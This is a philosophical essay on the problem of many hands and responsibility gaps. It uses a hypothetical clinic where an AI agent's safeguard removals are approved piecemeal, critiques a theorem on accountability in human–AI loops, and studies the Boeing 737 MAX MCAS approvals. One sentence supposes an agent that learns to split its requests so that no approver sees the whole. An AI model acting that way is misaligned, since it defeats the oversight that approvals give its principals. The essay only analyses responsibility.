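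In either case, the approver may have had options besides approving or refusing. Thompson suggests that government regulators may have had to allow the greater risks of deep-water drilling, but they had the authority to make the oil companies invest more in safety. A manager could have approved on condition that three safeguards remained, or asked the agent to wait a day. If the prompt had only two buttons and she had nobody to contact, her excuse is stronger, and the designer of the prompt should explain why it offered no other option.

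### "It was not my job to look at the whole"

Thompson accepts this excuse more readily than the others. Dobel (1988), reviewing one of Thompson's books in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, reports that Thompson thinks it appropriate most of the time, since nobody can be culpable for every policy they might have influenced. Organizations divide up work so that not everyone has to check everything. If the clinic had asked each manager only about the effect on her own department and told her that someone else was watching the total, she could fairly say that the total was not her job.

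The excuse can fail when important values are at stake or other people are not doing their jobs. Thompson's example is George Ball, an American official whose formal duties concerned Western Europe. Ball became the main internal opponent of escalation in the Vietnam War, and he later explained that he had not resigned over it because it wasn't his job. But President Johnson had made him a special adviser, and he had a privileged part in the deliberations on Vietnam, of which he was proud. By the same reasoning, a manager whom colleagues regularly consulted about backups could not retreat to her job description. (Ball had at least objected, and Thompson holds that people who fight a policy are less responsible than those who push it.)

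Encouraging people to look beyond their jobs carries a danger. Dobel cites the Iran-Contra affair, in which self-righteous officials went far outside their authority and deceived Congress. He also discusses John Burke, who would confine officials much more closely to their formal duties. Burke's position is more persuasive about taking control than about speaking up. A manager may have no authority to reverse a colleague's approval, but she doesn't need authority to tell him that two safeguards are already gone. Thompson thinks that people who know of a wrong but lack the power to correct it should still try to persuade others. "Not my job" can therefore excuse a manager for not looking, and often for not intervening, but hardly ever for keeping quiet about a danger she has seen.

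### Describing the failure more specifically

After hearing all the excuses, investigators may find nobody to blame for "the loss of the records". Thompson advises describing the outcome more specifically. Investigators may be unable to name any individual as a cause of the environmental harm from an oil spill, but may find it easier to identify who failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well.

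At the clinic, "the loss of the records" might be redescribed as "the failure to tell the agent that three safeguards must remain". If the operations manager wrote the agent's instructions and knew the rule, that failure was hers. The loss might also be described as "the use of an approval form that showed only one change", which was the work of whoever designed or adopted the form.

Thompson counts continuing practices among the outcomes people can be responsible for, and changing jobs does not end that responsibility. As Dobel recounts, Thompson blames Abe Beame for the accounting practices that helped bring on New York City's fiscal crisis, because Beame had been the city's controller and budget director before he became mayor. Thompson does not really blame him for what he had to do as mayor to control the crisis.

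The wording of a finding can make it easier or harder to tell who is to blame. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, also criticizes the September 11 commission for writing that "information was not shared", which doesn't show who failed to share it. If a finding reads "The operations manager left the three-safeguard rule out of the instructions", the clinic knows whom to question.

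Investigators can narrow the description of a failure so far that it covers only something somebody undoubtedly did, such as clicking a button. The failure they settle on has to be a real fault that contributed to the loss. Even then, as Thompson says, people can be responsible for specific and substantial mistakes without being responsible for the whole disaster.

### Questions for judging one approver

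An investigator can put these questions about each manager, in this order:

1. What exactly did she do wrong, if anything? She may have approved a change, failed to ask about others, or kept quiet about a danger.
2. Did that contribute to the loss? If not, she may be to blame for carelessness, but not for the loss.
3. What did she know about the other changes at the time?
4. If she did not know, should she have asked, and would asking have revealed the danger? If the answer to either part is no, her ignorance excuses her for the loss.
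5. What else could she have done, and at what cost? Consider a conditional approval and a warning as well as a refusal.
6. Would a reasonable alternative have lowered her chance of contributing to the loss, judged by what she knew or should have known? If not, she is not to blame for it.
7. Did her job, or a role she had taken on in practice, require more of her than of the others?
8. Does she say that someone else would have approved? Disregard this unless the replacement would have been blameless and she could not have warned anyone.

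## Whether anyone answers for the whole result

Suppose all five managers have good excuses. Each justifiably believed that hers was the only change, and she would not have learned otherwise by asking. Each can account for one removal, but nobody seems to answer for the loss of the records.

Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids, in which nobody is individually responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The clinic has both problems. Braham and van Hees apply their tests of causation and avoidance separately to each feature, good or bad.

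By that standard, each manager is responsible for the removal of her own safeguard, because she approved it and could have refused. But nobody is responsible for the drop below three safeguards, because each manager justifiably believed four would remain.

### Outcomes that nobody is responsible for

The philosopher Philip Pettit suggested that voids can arise from a puzzle about committees. Suppose three people must decide whether to delete an old archive. Their rule is to delete it only if it is a duplicate, nobody uses it and the law allows its deletion. Each member doubts a different one of these conditions:

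| | Is it a duplicate? | Is it unused? | Is deletion legal? | Should we delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

If the committee votes on the three conditions, each passes by two votes to one and the committee gets rid of the archive, although all three members wanted to keep it. Pettit claims that nobody can hold any of them responsible for a decision they all opposed.

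Braham and van Hees disagree. Each member could have voted "no" on every condition and so avoided contributing to the deletion. There is a void only if it would be wrong to vote against one's honest opinion, so they call this a normative void. They think such voting is a reasonable alternative. That seems right for a committee choosing what to do, but it is harder to accept for a panel of experts whose job is to report facts. (Any member could also have asked for a vote on the deletion itself.)

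An epistemic void, like the one among the clinic's managers, arises when everyone has a false but justified belief that rules out the danger. Braham and van Hees once argued that the conditions for epistemic voids are too peculiar to worry about, but they now admit that this is unconvincing outside committees. Members of a committee usually hear what the others are deciding, which the clinic's managers did not.

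A void can arise even if everyone understands the situation. In another of Braham and van Hees's examples, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each has to guess between Grand Central Station and Café Central, and they guess differently. Neither is responsible for missing the other, because neither had an option with a better chance of success. Something similar could happen to two managers who know that exactly one more safeguard has to be removed that evening but cannot reach each other. They might both approve a removal, or neither might.

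Some responsibility voids are harmless, but Braham and van Hees give a practical reason to rule them out where the harm is serious. If someone is always responsible, that person has a reason to prevent the harm from happening again.

An investigator who finds no one responsible should first check whether the list of people considered is too short. Even if all five managers who gave approvals are excused, someone else at the clinic may be responsible, such as the operations manager who wrote the agent's instructions.

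### Different people responsible for different features

Braham and van Hees illustrate fragmentation with an economics department that must hire one of three candidates. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favor of Ben.

A member who voted for Alice helped produce the tie and so helped get Ben hired. She is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely. She is not responsible for it hiring a man, because she voted for the only woman. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for it hiring a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

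This seems fair, since the members did different things. But anyone comparing their responsibility has to decide how much each feature matters, and people who want to escape blame can dispute each decision. Braham and van Hees also see some unfairness in holding people with equal roles responsible for different things.

Their third worry is that people can become responsible for results they detest. In the 2000 American presidential election, people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida could have reduced their chance of contributing to George W. Bush's victory by voting for Al Gore. On this account they are responsible for Bush's victory, though most of them held views much further from Bush's than from Gore's. They could have avoided that responsibility only by giving up the chance to express their own values.

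Braham and van Hees still prefer fragmentation to voids, and for the clinic they are right. Organizations divide up work all the time, and it is useful to know which manager answers for which safeguard. This division becomes dangerous when nobody answers for how many safeguards remain.

### Why ruling out both requires a dictator

Braham and van Hees prove that any procedure that never produces a void or fragmented responsibility must have a dictator, meaning one person who can force any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do.

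The proof considers people who back different outcomes. Backing an outcome means choosing whatever gives you the greatest chance of causing it, and Braham and van Hees assume that this choice also gives you the smallest chance of causing any other outcome. Someone who backs outcome x is therefore not responsible for x not happening.

Suppose a procedure has no voids and no fragmentation, meaning that every feature of an outcome has someone responsible for it, and anyone responsible for one feature is responsible for all of them. Suppose also that everybody backs some option and the outcome is y. A person who backed a different option, x, is not responsible for the fact that x did not happen. That fact is a feature of the outcome, so this person is not responsible for any of it. Only people who backed y can be responsible, and since someone must be, at least one person backed y.

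Roughly, this means that the people who backed other outcomes could not have changed the result, because if they could have, they would have been responsible for part of it. So if a group gets the outcome it backs while everyone else backs something different, that group can force the outcome whatever the others do.

The rest of the proof shrinks the group. Everyone together can force x. Take the smallest group that can do so, and suppose it has at least two members. Let one member switch to y while the rest of the group backs x and everyone outside it backs z:

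- The outcome cannot be z, because the outsiders could then force z while the group could force x.
- It cannot be x, because a smaller group could then force x.
- It must therefore be y, which means that the one member can force y alone.

A similar argument shows that this member can also force x alone, so the smallest group that can force x has one member, not two. By the same reasoning, for each other outcome there is also one person who can force it. It must be the same person every time, because two people cannot force different outcomes at once.

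The argument needs at least three outcomes. With only two, a majority vote can avoid both problems, because each outcome has just one feature to be responsible for. The theorem also assumes that every option is reasonable, that any grouping of outcomes counts as a feature, and that formal roles make no difference. Braham and van Hees accept that many features are trivial, such as whether the person hired is bald. But their proof does not use every feature, so they doubt that voids would affect only the trivial ones.

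The theorem implies only that some possible decision without a dictator would go wrong, not that every such decision does. One of Braham and van Hees's examples shows this, and it also shows why a person with a veto is not a dictator. In the clinic's terms, three managers must each say "halt", "delay" or "proceed". One "halt" halts the plan. Otherwise, one "delay" delays it, and it proceeds only if all three say "proceed". Every manager can stop the plan, but none can single-handedly make it proceed, so there is no dictator.

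Suppose each manager is certain that the others will say "proceed", and all three say it. Each is then responsible for every feature of the result: the plan went ahead, nobody halted it and nobody delayed it. There is neither a void nor fragmentation. But if one of them says "halt" instead, that manager is responsible for every feature of the result, while the other two are responsible only for the plan not being delayed.

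An outcome owner who can stop a plan but cannot make others approve it is not a dictator either. Appointing her would not rule out every void and every case of fragmentation, but the clinic does not need it to. If she knows that several removals are under way and lets them continue, she helps to cause the loss when she could have avoided doing so, and is therefore responsible for the feature of the outcome that matters most to the patients.

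### Gaps that come from unpredictable machines

Five clerks carrying five paper forms could have produced the same responsibility void without AI. Philosophers also discuss cases such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill, in which individuals were responsible but their joint responsibility seems too small for the harm (Da Silva 2024, *Responsibility Gaps*).

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for a different problem, one that can arise with only one person and one machine. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarizes his argument as saying that no human can be held responsible for what a learning machine does if its behavior is impossible in principle to predict.

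The clinic's agent did exactly what each request described, and anyone who had seen all five requests and knew the rule could have predicted the result. Making the agent more predictable would therefore not have saved the records. Sharing information among the managers would have closed the clinic's gap, but it would not help against a machine that nobody can predict. The two gaps can occur together, for example if an agent unexpectedly learns to split up its requests, and an inquiry would then need to deal with both.

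### A proposed proof that full accountability is impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga go further than Matthias and offer a theorem about feedback loops that include both people and AI agents. In one of their examples, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, a doctor reviews the treatment recommendations, and her updates go back to the diagnostic model.

One measure of an agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, executive autonomy, is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The second, epistemic autonomy, is 1 − I/H, where H is the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs and I is how much of that uncertainty knowing the supervisor's beliefs would remove. An agent that acts outside approval 90% of the time and has an epistemic autonomy of 0.89 has an overall autonomy of about 0.8.

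Tibebu and Shemtaga then lay down four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome among the people and AI agents involved:

- **Attributability:** only those who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome given what they did and what they knew.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one share reaches some fixed minimum.
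- **Completeness:** the shares add up to one.

The proof depends on a lemma about foresight. If a is the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop, there are outcomes to which no member of the loop can assign a probability above 1 − a. Only members of the loop affect these outcomes, so by Attributability nobody else can have a share of the responsibility. If the loop has n members, their shares can therefore total at most n(1 − a). Completeness requires the shares to total one, which is impossible when a is greater than 1 − 1/n.

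With three members, the threshold is 2/3. If autonomy is 0.8, each share is at most 0.2 and the total is at most 0.6, so at least 0.4 of the responsibility is unassigned. The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity.

Most of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples fall below the threshold of 2/3. They give the medical loop an autonomy of 0.175, which is far below it, and an invented group of trading agents 0.621, which is close to it. They also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. They say this checks whether the model is consistent with itself, not whether it describes real systems.

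### Problems with the proof

There is a missing 0.4 only if responsibility has a fixed total, which the case of the two assassins gave us reason to doubt. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the fixed total partly by appealing to joint and several liability, under which each defendant is liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. But when three people are each liable for the whole harm, their liability is not divided into shares that add up to one.

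They also consider requiring the shares to reach only some smaller total, γ. The threshold then becomes 1 − γ/n, so a loop of three with an autonomy of 0.8 would pass if γ were 0.6. This still assumes that the shares must reach some total. Dropping that assumption removes the contradiction, although the Foreseeability Bound would still limit each member's share to 0.2.

Under the formula, adding two people to the loop of three raises the maximum total from 0.6 to 1 and leaves no responsibility unassigned, even if the newcomers understand the agent no better than the others do. In the problem of many hands, adding people makes it harder to find anyone responsible, so the opposite result here suggests that the theorem is about unpredictable machines instead.

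The lemma about foresight is a more serious problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the other members of a loop can access only a fraction of the information behind an agent's actions, and conclude that those members cannot predict the outcome with a probability higher than that fraction. This doesn't follow, because people can often predict a common outcome without any inside information.

Suppose the agent chooses one of twenty clean-up routines, all equally likely as far as anyone else can tell, and nineteen would make the records impossible to restore. A manager who knows nothing about the agent's reasons can still put the chance of that outcome at 95%. The lemma would limit her to 20% if the agent's autonomy were 0.8, and to zero if it were 1, even though the outcome is nearly certain.

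The argument goes wrong in the appendix. The proof for one person and one agent starts with a limit that includes the outcome's base rate (how probable it was anyway) and adds an allowance for what the person knows, but its conclusion omits the base rate without explanation. The longer proof for loops, which the theorem relies on, never includes the base rate. The lemma is therefore false as stated, and the theorem does not follow from it.

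If the theorem were restricted to rare outcomes, which nobody can predict with high probability, it would not need loops or AI. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone on his way home, and he does. Under the Foreseeability Bound, his share of the responsibility could not exceed 0.1%, and the other 99.9% would belong to nobody. That is a good reason to reject the bound. To be responsible, a person must have been able to foresee a serious risk, but the harm does not have to have been likely.

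Even a sound version of the theorem would not explain the clinic case. It does not apply to chains without feedback, such as when officials review an AI system's drafts and then act themselves. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that responsibility in such chains can always be fully allocated, however autonomous the agents are. Even if the clinic's agent and each manager are treated as a loop of two, because the manager's answer went back to the agent, the agent removed nothing without a manager's approval. Its executive autonomy, and therefore its overall autonomy, was about zero, so under the theorem, full accountability would be possible there.

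Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that their result no longer holds if the requirement to have caused the outcome applies only to the group as a whole. That raises the question of whether a group can be responsible.

### Holding the organization responsible

*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) defends the view, which List developed with Pettit, that an organization can be responsible for a harm over and above its members. One of its examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found extremely sloppy safety standards throughout the company, yet no individual was found legally responsible to an extent that seemed to match the harm.

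List asks whether a group meets the conditions that people have to meet to be responsible. It must be able to make judgments about right and wrong and act on them, have the relevant information or reasonable access to it, and have control over its choices. He does not argue that the company must have been responsible because otherwise nobody would be. People can be hurt in a freak stampede in a town center without anyone having done anything wrong, and a crowd of pedestrians is hardly an agent that could answer for it.

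The clinic meets the information condition better than any of its managers, because it could have had someone compare the five requests. If it has a working process for deciding what it ought to do, such as a board that reviews risks to patients, there is a good case under List's conditions for holding it responsible even if every manager has an excuse.

Critics of group responsibility deny that organizations have beliefs or intentions of their own. Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, thought such talk was plainly metaphorical. On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that most workers are. List accepts that this may be true of a social class but denies that it is true of a well-organized body. Pettit's example supports List's view, because the committee decided to delete the archive although no member wanted to. Its decision therefore cannot be shorthand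 for what most members wanted.

J. Angelo Corlett has a more practical objection. According to *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* (Giubilini and Levy, 2018), he holds that blaming Exxon for an oil spill really means blaming certain directors and senior managers. He thinks a company could in principle have intentions of its own but rarely does, because the beliefs and desires of powerful individuals usually explain its actions. This is a useful warning against blaming "the clinic" for a decision its director made. It is less helpful when the powerful individuals decided only to save money and nobody decided to leave the clinic without enough safeguards.

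Giubilini and Levy assume that organizations can be morally responsible but deny that this responsibility is genuinely collective. A chief executive acting alone can make a company release waste into a river by signing a form, so a company's action need not be something that several people do together. In their view, the company bears ordinary individual responsibility as a very large individual. They reserve collective responsibility for people who act jointly, such as a group lifting a heavy table. The five managers did not act jointly, since none knew about the others, but the patients could still hold the clinic responsible as a single agent.

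That would give them someone to complain to and perhaps to sue. But it would not settle which of the clinic's staff should have counted the safeguards, and someone would still have to give the explanation on the clinic's behalf.

### Whether responsibility is missing, and whether it matters

Kiener points out in *AI and Responsibility* that a responsibility gap exists only when responsibility is both absent and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this is not a gap, because nobody thinks anyone should be.

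Peter Königs questioned in 2022 whether responsibility gaps are a problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga count him among those who think existing institutions can cope with the remaining uncertainty. This is plausible for compensation, because an insurer could pay the clinic's patients without anyone proving who was to blame. It is much less plausible for prevention, because the insurer would not count the safeguards during the next plan, and nobody else would unless the clinic gave someone that duty. But the clinic could assign that duty without finding anyone to blame for the last loss, so Königs may be right that some gaps in blame do not need filling.

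Kiener mainly argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a lack of them, if being responsible means being answerable. On his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they were not at fault.

Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child despite taking every reasonable care. It would be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and say that it had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to satisfy still gives us reason to do the next best thing. The driver can no longer protect the child, so he should answer to the family.

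David Shoemaker's view implies that this is not moral responsibility, because he holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgment. But his view does not show that the driver may refuse to speak to the parents, and the clinic case depends only on the part of Kiener's argument that establishes a duty to explain.

Kiener's conditions cover a lot of people. All five managers contributed to the loss, and staff who control patient records presumably have a duty to guard them. The operations manager, the designer of the approval form and the engineers who built the agent may be answerable too. A small contribution does not exempt anyone, although it may make the obligation to answer less pressing.

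Kiener also insists that people who contribute to a single, indivisible harm are answerable for all of it. But that does not mean any of them can explain how it all happened. Each manager could truthfully tell the patients that she had approved one removal and thought the other safeguards were still there. After hearing this from all five managers, the patients still would not know why nobody had noticed the other removals.

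Kiener acknowledges that abundance also creates a dilemma. If very many people are answerable, holding them all to account is impractical, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The clinic could question five managers in an afternoon, but not a thousand people who had each approved slightly more compression of its X-rays.

Kiener suggests that a suitably placed person can take responsibility. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener replies that the volunteer may have been answerable all along, and that by stepping forward she permits others to hold her answerable without treating her unjustly. The head of the clinic could take responsibility after the records are lost, but she might know no more about the five removals than the patients do. If she took it before the agent sent its first request, she could ask to see every removal while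 there was still time to refuse one.

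## A real chain of approvals: the Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software

Real cases are messier than the clinic example, in which the managers all lacked the same piece of information and nobody had hidden it from them. Between 2012 and 2017, managers at Boeing and officials at its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approved a series of changes to the 737 airliner. People also proposed these changes, and no AI agent took part. One change was flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost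 control.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of who decided what. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Much of the technical detail comes from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), which the FAA set up with specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

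### How the software grew

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. Test pilots then felt the control column slacken in some steep maneuvers, when regulations required a smooth response. The MCAS software corrected this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small adjustable wing at the tail. The software acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, meaning the nose was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air.

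The first version worked only at high speed and in maneuvers that pressed the pilots into their seats. Test pilots later found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover that as well:

| | First version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | High only | High and low |
| Kind of flight | High g-force maneuvers | Ordinary flight as well |
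| Largest stabilizer movement | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Both versions read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, and both could act more than once. Boeing had been more cautious with an earlier MCAS on a military tanker. The tanker's system used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer once per activation, and let a pilot stop it by pulling back on the stick.

Boeing assumed that if MCAS went wrong, a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. According to JATR, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move a little over one degree in that time. The stabilizer would have stopped by itself after about two seconds under the old limit but could keep moving for about nine under the new one, so the outcome depended much more on how fast the pilot reacted.

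Boeing already had evidence that some pilots would be too slow. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic", a word the FAA uses for failures likely to kill several people. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should design MCAS assuming that some pilots would not recognize the problem in time. Boeing repeated the test result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no record that anyone told the FAA.

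### Who approved what, and what they knew

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, emphasizing that MCAS was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, accepted the plan.

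In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was, and Boeing did not change the design.

The two most important approvals came on the morning of March 30, 2016. At about eight o'clock, Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX program, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the redesign. Teal later told the House committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. Leverkuhn had not known about the slow reaction either.

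At 11:16, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. He wrote that MCAS operated only far outside normal flying conditions. This was a fair description of the first version, but Boeing had replaced it three hours earlier. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign. The official did not know about it and agreed to the deletion.

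That June, a test pilot reported that MCAS kept undoing his attempts to adjust the stabilizer. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor recommended looking into it. When another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Someone else pointed out that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer far out of position, but did not think this was a safety problem. Participants in a June 22 meeting concluded that a possible sensor fault required no redesign, and that the small changes they agreed on needed no more flight tests.

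The FAA at first kept the right to approve the two main safety analyses covering MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated approval of that analysis to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft on March 8, 2017.

Boeing says it told the FAA many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw it do so in flight tests. That may well be true, but JATR found that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments and went to groups that were not in contact with one another. Others at the FAA may have known about the redesign while the official who approved the change to the manual did not.

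### The safety analyses nobody redid

Boeing's engineers based their analysis of how MCAS might fail on Revision C of its software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the safety assessment. It also left the low-speed role out of the certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment.

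Boeing had studied only the combination of sensor failures it considered worst, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Because it had already rated that combination as catastrophic, it did not repeat the study after adding MCAS. It never separately examined a false reading from one sensor alone, the failure that set off MCAS on both flights.

The rules for modified aircraft made this easier to miss. They require a manufacturer to examine each change and the areas it affects. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the examination, even though they affected MCAS. JATR therefore recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensors.

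More generally, JATR found that Boeing had presented each change separately and had mostly analyzed risks one change or subsystem at a time. It concluded that the rules worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects. Its members wanted the FAA to evaluate how every change affected the whole aircraft, including the flight and maintenance crews. Regulators would assume that a change affected the whole aircraft until someone showed otherwise. A similar rule would have made the clinic's managers ask about the other safeguards before removing one.

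### Which decisions caused the crashes

The but-for test cleared every manager at the clinic because there were more approvals than were needed to cause the harm. It works better for Boeing, where the decisions were not interchangeable.

Without the redesign, MCAS would almost certainly not have acted on either flight, because neither aircraft was in the kind of maneuver the first version required. If Leverkuhn and Teal could each have blocked the redesign, each approval passes the but-for test. If either could have authorized it alone, neither approval passes, but both still count as causes under the NESS test. The decision to rely on one sensor was also clearly a cause, since comparing the two sensors would have exposed the false reading. Boeing added such a comparison after the crashes.

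The effect of deleting MCAS from the manual is harder to judge. The pilots in the Lion Air crash had no description of MCAS to help them recognize the problem. But a different crew had met the same problem on the aircraft's previous flight and landed without that description, so it was not necessary for landing safely. Boeing told airlines about MCAS in a message four months before the Ethiopian crash, so although the deletion may have contributed to both crashes, the case is weaker for the second.

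Responsibility here is fragmented in the sense used earlier. Some people are responsible for the low-speed range, some for the single sensor and others for the missing page in the manual. The safety assessment was supposed to bring these together, but it described an older version of the software.

### Who was to blame

The FAA official who agreed to the deletion most resembles a manager at the clinic and, on the evidence available, has a good excuse. The official had a plausible description from the person whose job was to provide it, and no apparent reason to suspect that Boeing had changed the system that morning. A request to delete a flight-control system from a manual may deserve a call to the engineers certifying it, but those engineers were receiving fragmentary information, so the call might not have revealed the redesign.

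Teal's ignorance excuses him much less. By his own account, he was responsible for the aircraft's requirements, design, testing and certification, so he cannot say it was not his job. Asking would also have helped, since an authorized representative had raised the question of the single sensor three months earlier, and a revision of the document recording the slow reaction is dated the same day as the meeting where he approved the redesign. He is less to blame because no engineers reported directly to him and people who knew about the test had not told him. But a chief engineer who approves a fourfold increase in the movement of a flight-control surface should know what triggers that movement.

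Boeing's authorized representatives are harder to judge as a group. At least four of them prepared, reviewed, approved or received documents that mentioned the ten-second reaction, and the House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. No rule specifically required them to, but that is a weaker defense for someone whose role was to act for the regulator than for an ordinary employee. The representative who asked about the sensor spoke up more than once inside Boeing. JATR found that Boeing's procedures required representatives to try to settle such questions internally first, and it saw signs of undue pressure on them. Much of the blame for the silence therefore belongs to whoever designed and kept those procedures.

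Forkner's responsibility depends on when he learned of the redesign. If he did not know about it on March 30, he passed on a false description in good faith. But in November 2016, after seeing MCAS act at low speed in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. In January 2017, he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document. His ignorance could excuse the March request, but not a failure to correct it once he knew.

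The Boeing case therefore differs from the pure problem of many hands in two important ways. Some people withheld information that the approvers needed, and some gave warnings that their colleagues dismissed. Investigators can find individual faults without a new theory of responsibility, although no single fault seems proportionate to 346 deaths.

### How the inquiries assigned responsibility

The House committee was the most willing to assign blame. It concluded that Boeing had failed in designing the aircraft and the FAA in overseeing it, and it described what named managers had and had not known. One political party wrote the report, but it published the emails and interview answers behind many of its conclusions, so readers can check the reasoning.

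JATR focused on the process and seldom singled out individuals. It noted that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500. JATR criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge it independently, but did not object to delegation itself. It believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

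A third inquiry was much more favorable. The US transportation secretary appointed the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) called the certification system effective and found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process and that the FAA had chosen its level of involvement appropriately. The FAA had initially kept 58 of 93 certification plans and delegated more as its confidence grew. By November 2016, according to the House committee, it had delegated 79 of 91. The Special Committee also asked a range of experts whether certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer, and all said no.

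These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. JATR also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which standards applied to a modified aircraft. The disagreement is about how reassuring that compliance is. The House committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the rules were inadequate. This is more convincing than treating compliance as a defense, because the rules allowed Boeing to examine the changes without adequately examining their combined effect.

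The Special Committee had instructions to collect information and not to find fault, so the fact that it blamed no one isn't evidence that no one was to blame. Its list of the aircraft's twelve significant changes shows how little prominence MCAS had, since the software came under the eleventh item, "system revisions". The committee recommended that regulators review the cumulative effect of multiple changes, which carries particular weight because its members otherwise thought the certification system worked well.

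### What the courts decided

In January 2021, the US Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution of Boeing on a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The agreement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, Forkner. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted him of all four remaining counts of wire fraud. Boeing had admitted to a deception by its employees, yet the only employee to stand trial for it was found not guilty. The acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, which is a much higher standard than an inquiry needs to find that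 someone should have corrected a mistake.

The case against Boeing took longer to end. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that the company had broken the agreement, and Boeing offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. The Justice Department then agreed not to prosecute. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at the department's request, though he disagreed with the decision, as Wicho (2025) reported in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*. Payments from a $444.5 million fund for the victims' estates were about to begin in September 2026, according to Ryan (2026) in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. The fund averages about $1.28 million for each person killed.

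Civil courts have had an easier task because Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) describes how Naoise Connolly Ryan heard the company admit 100% responsibility in open court. The jury awarded the family $29 million (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026). Such an admission settles who must pay but does not identify which people at Boeing should have acted differently.

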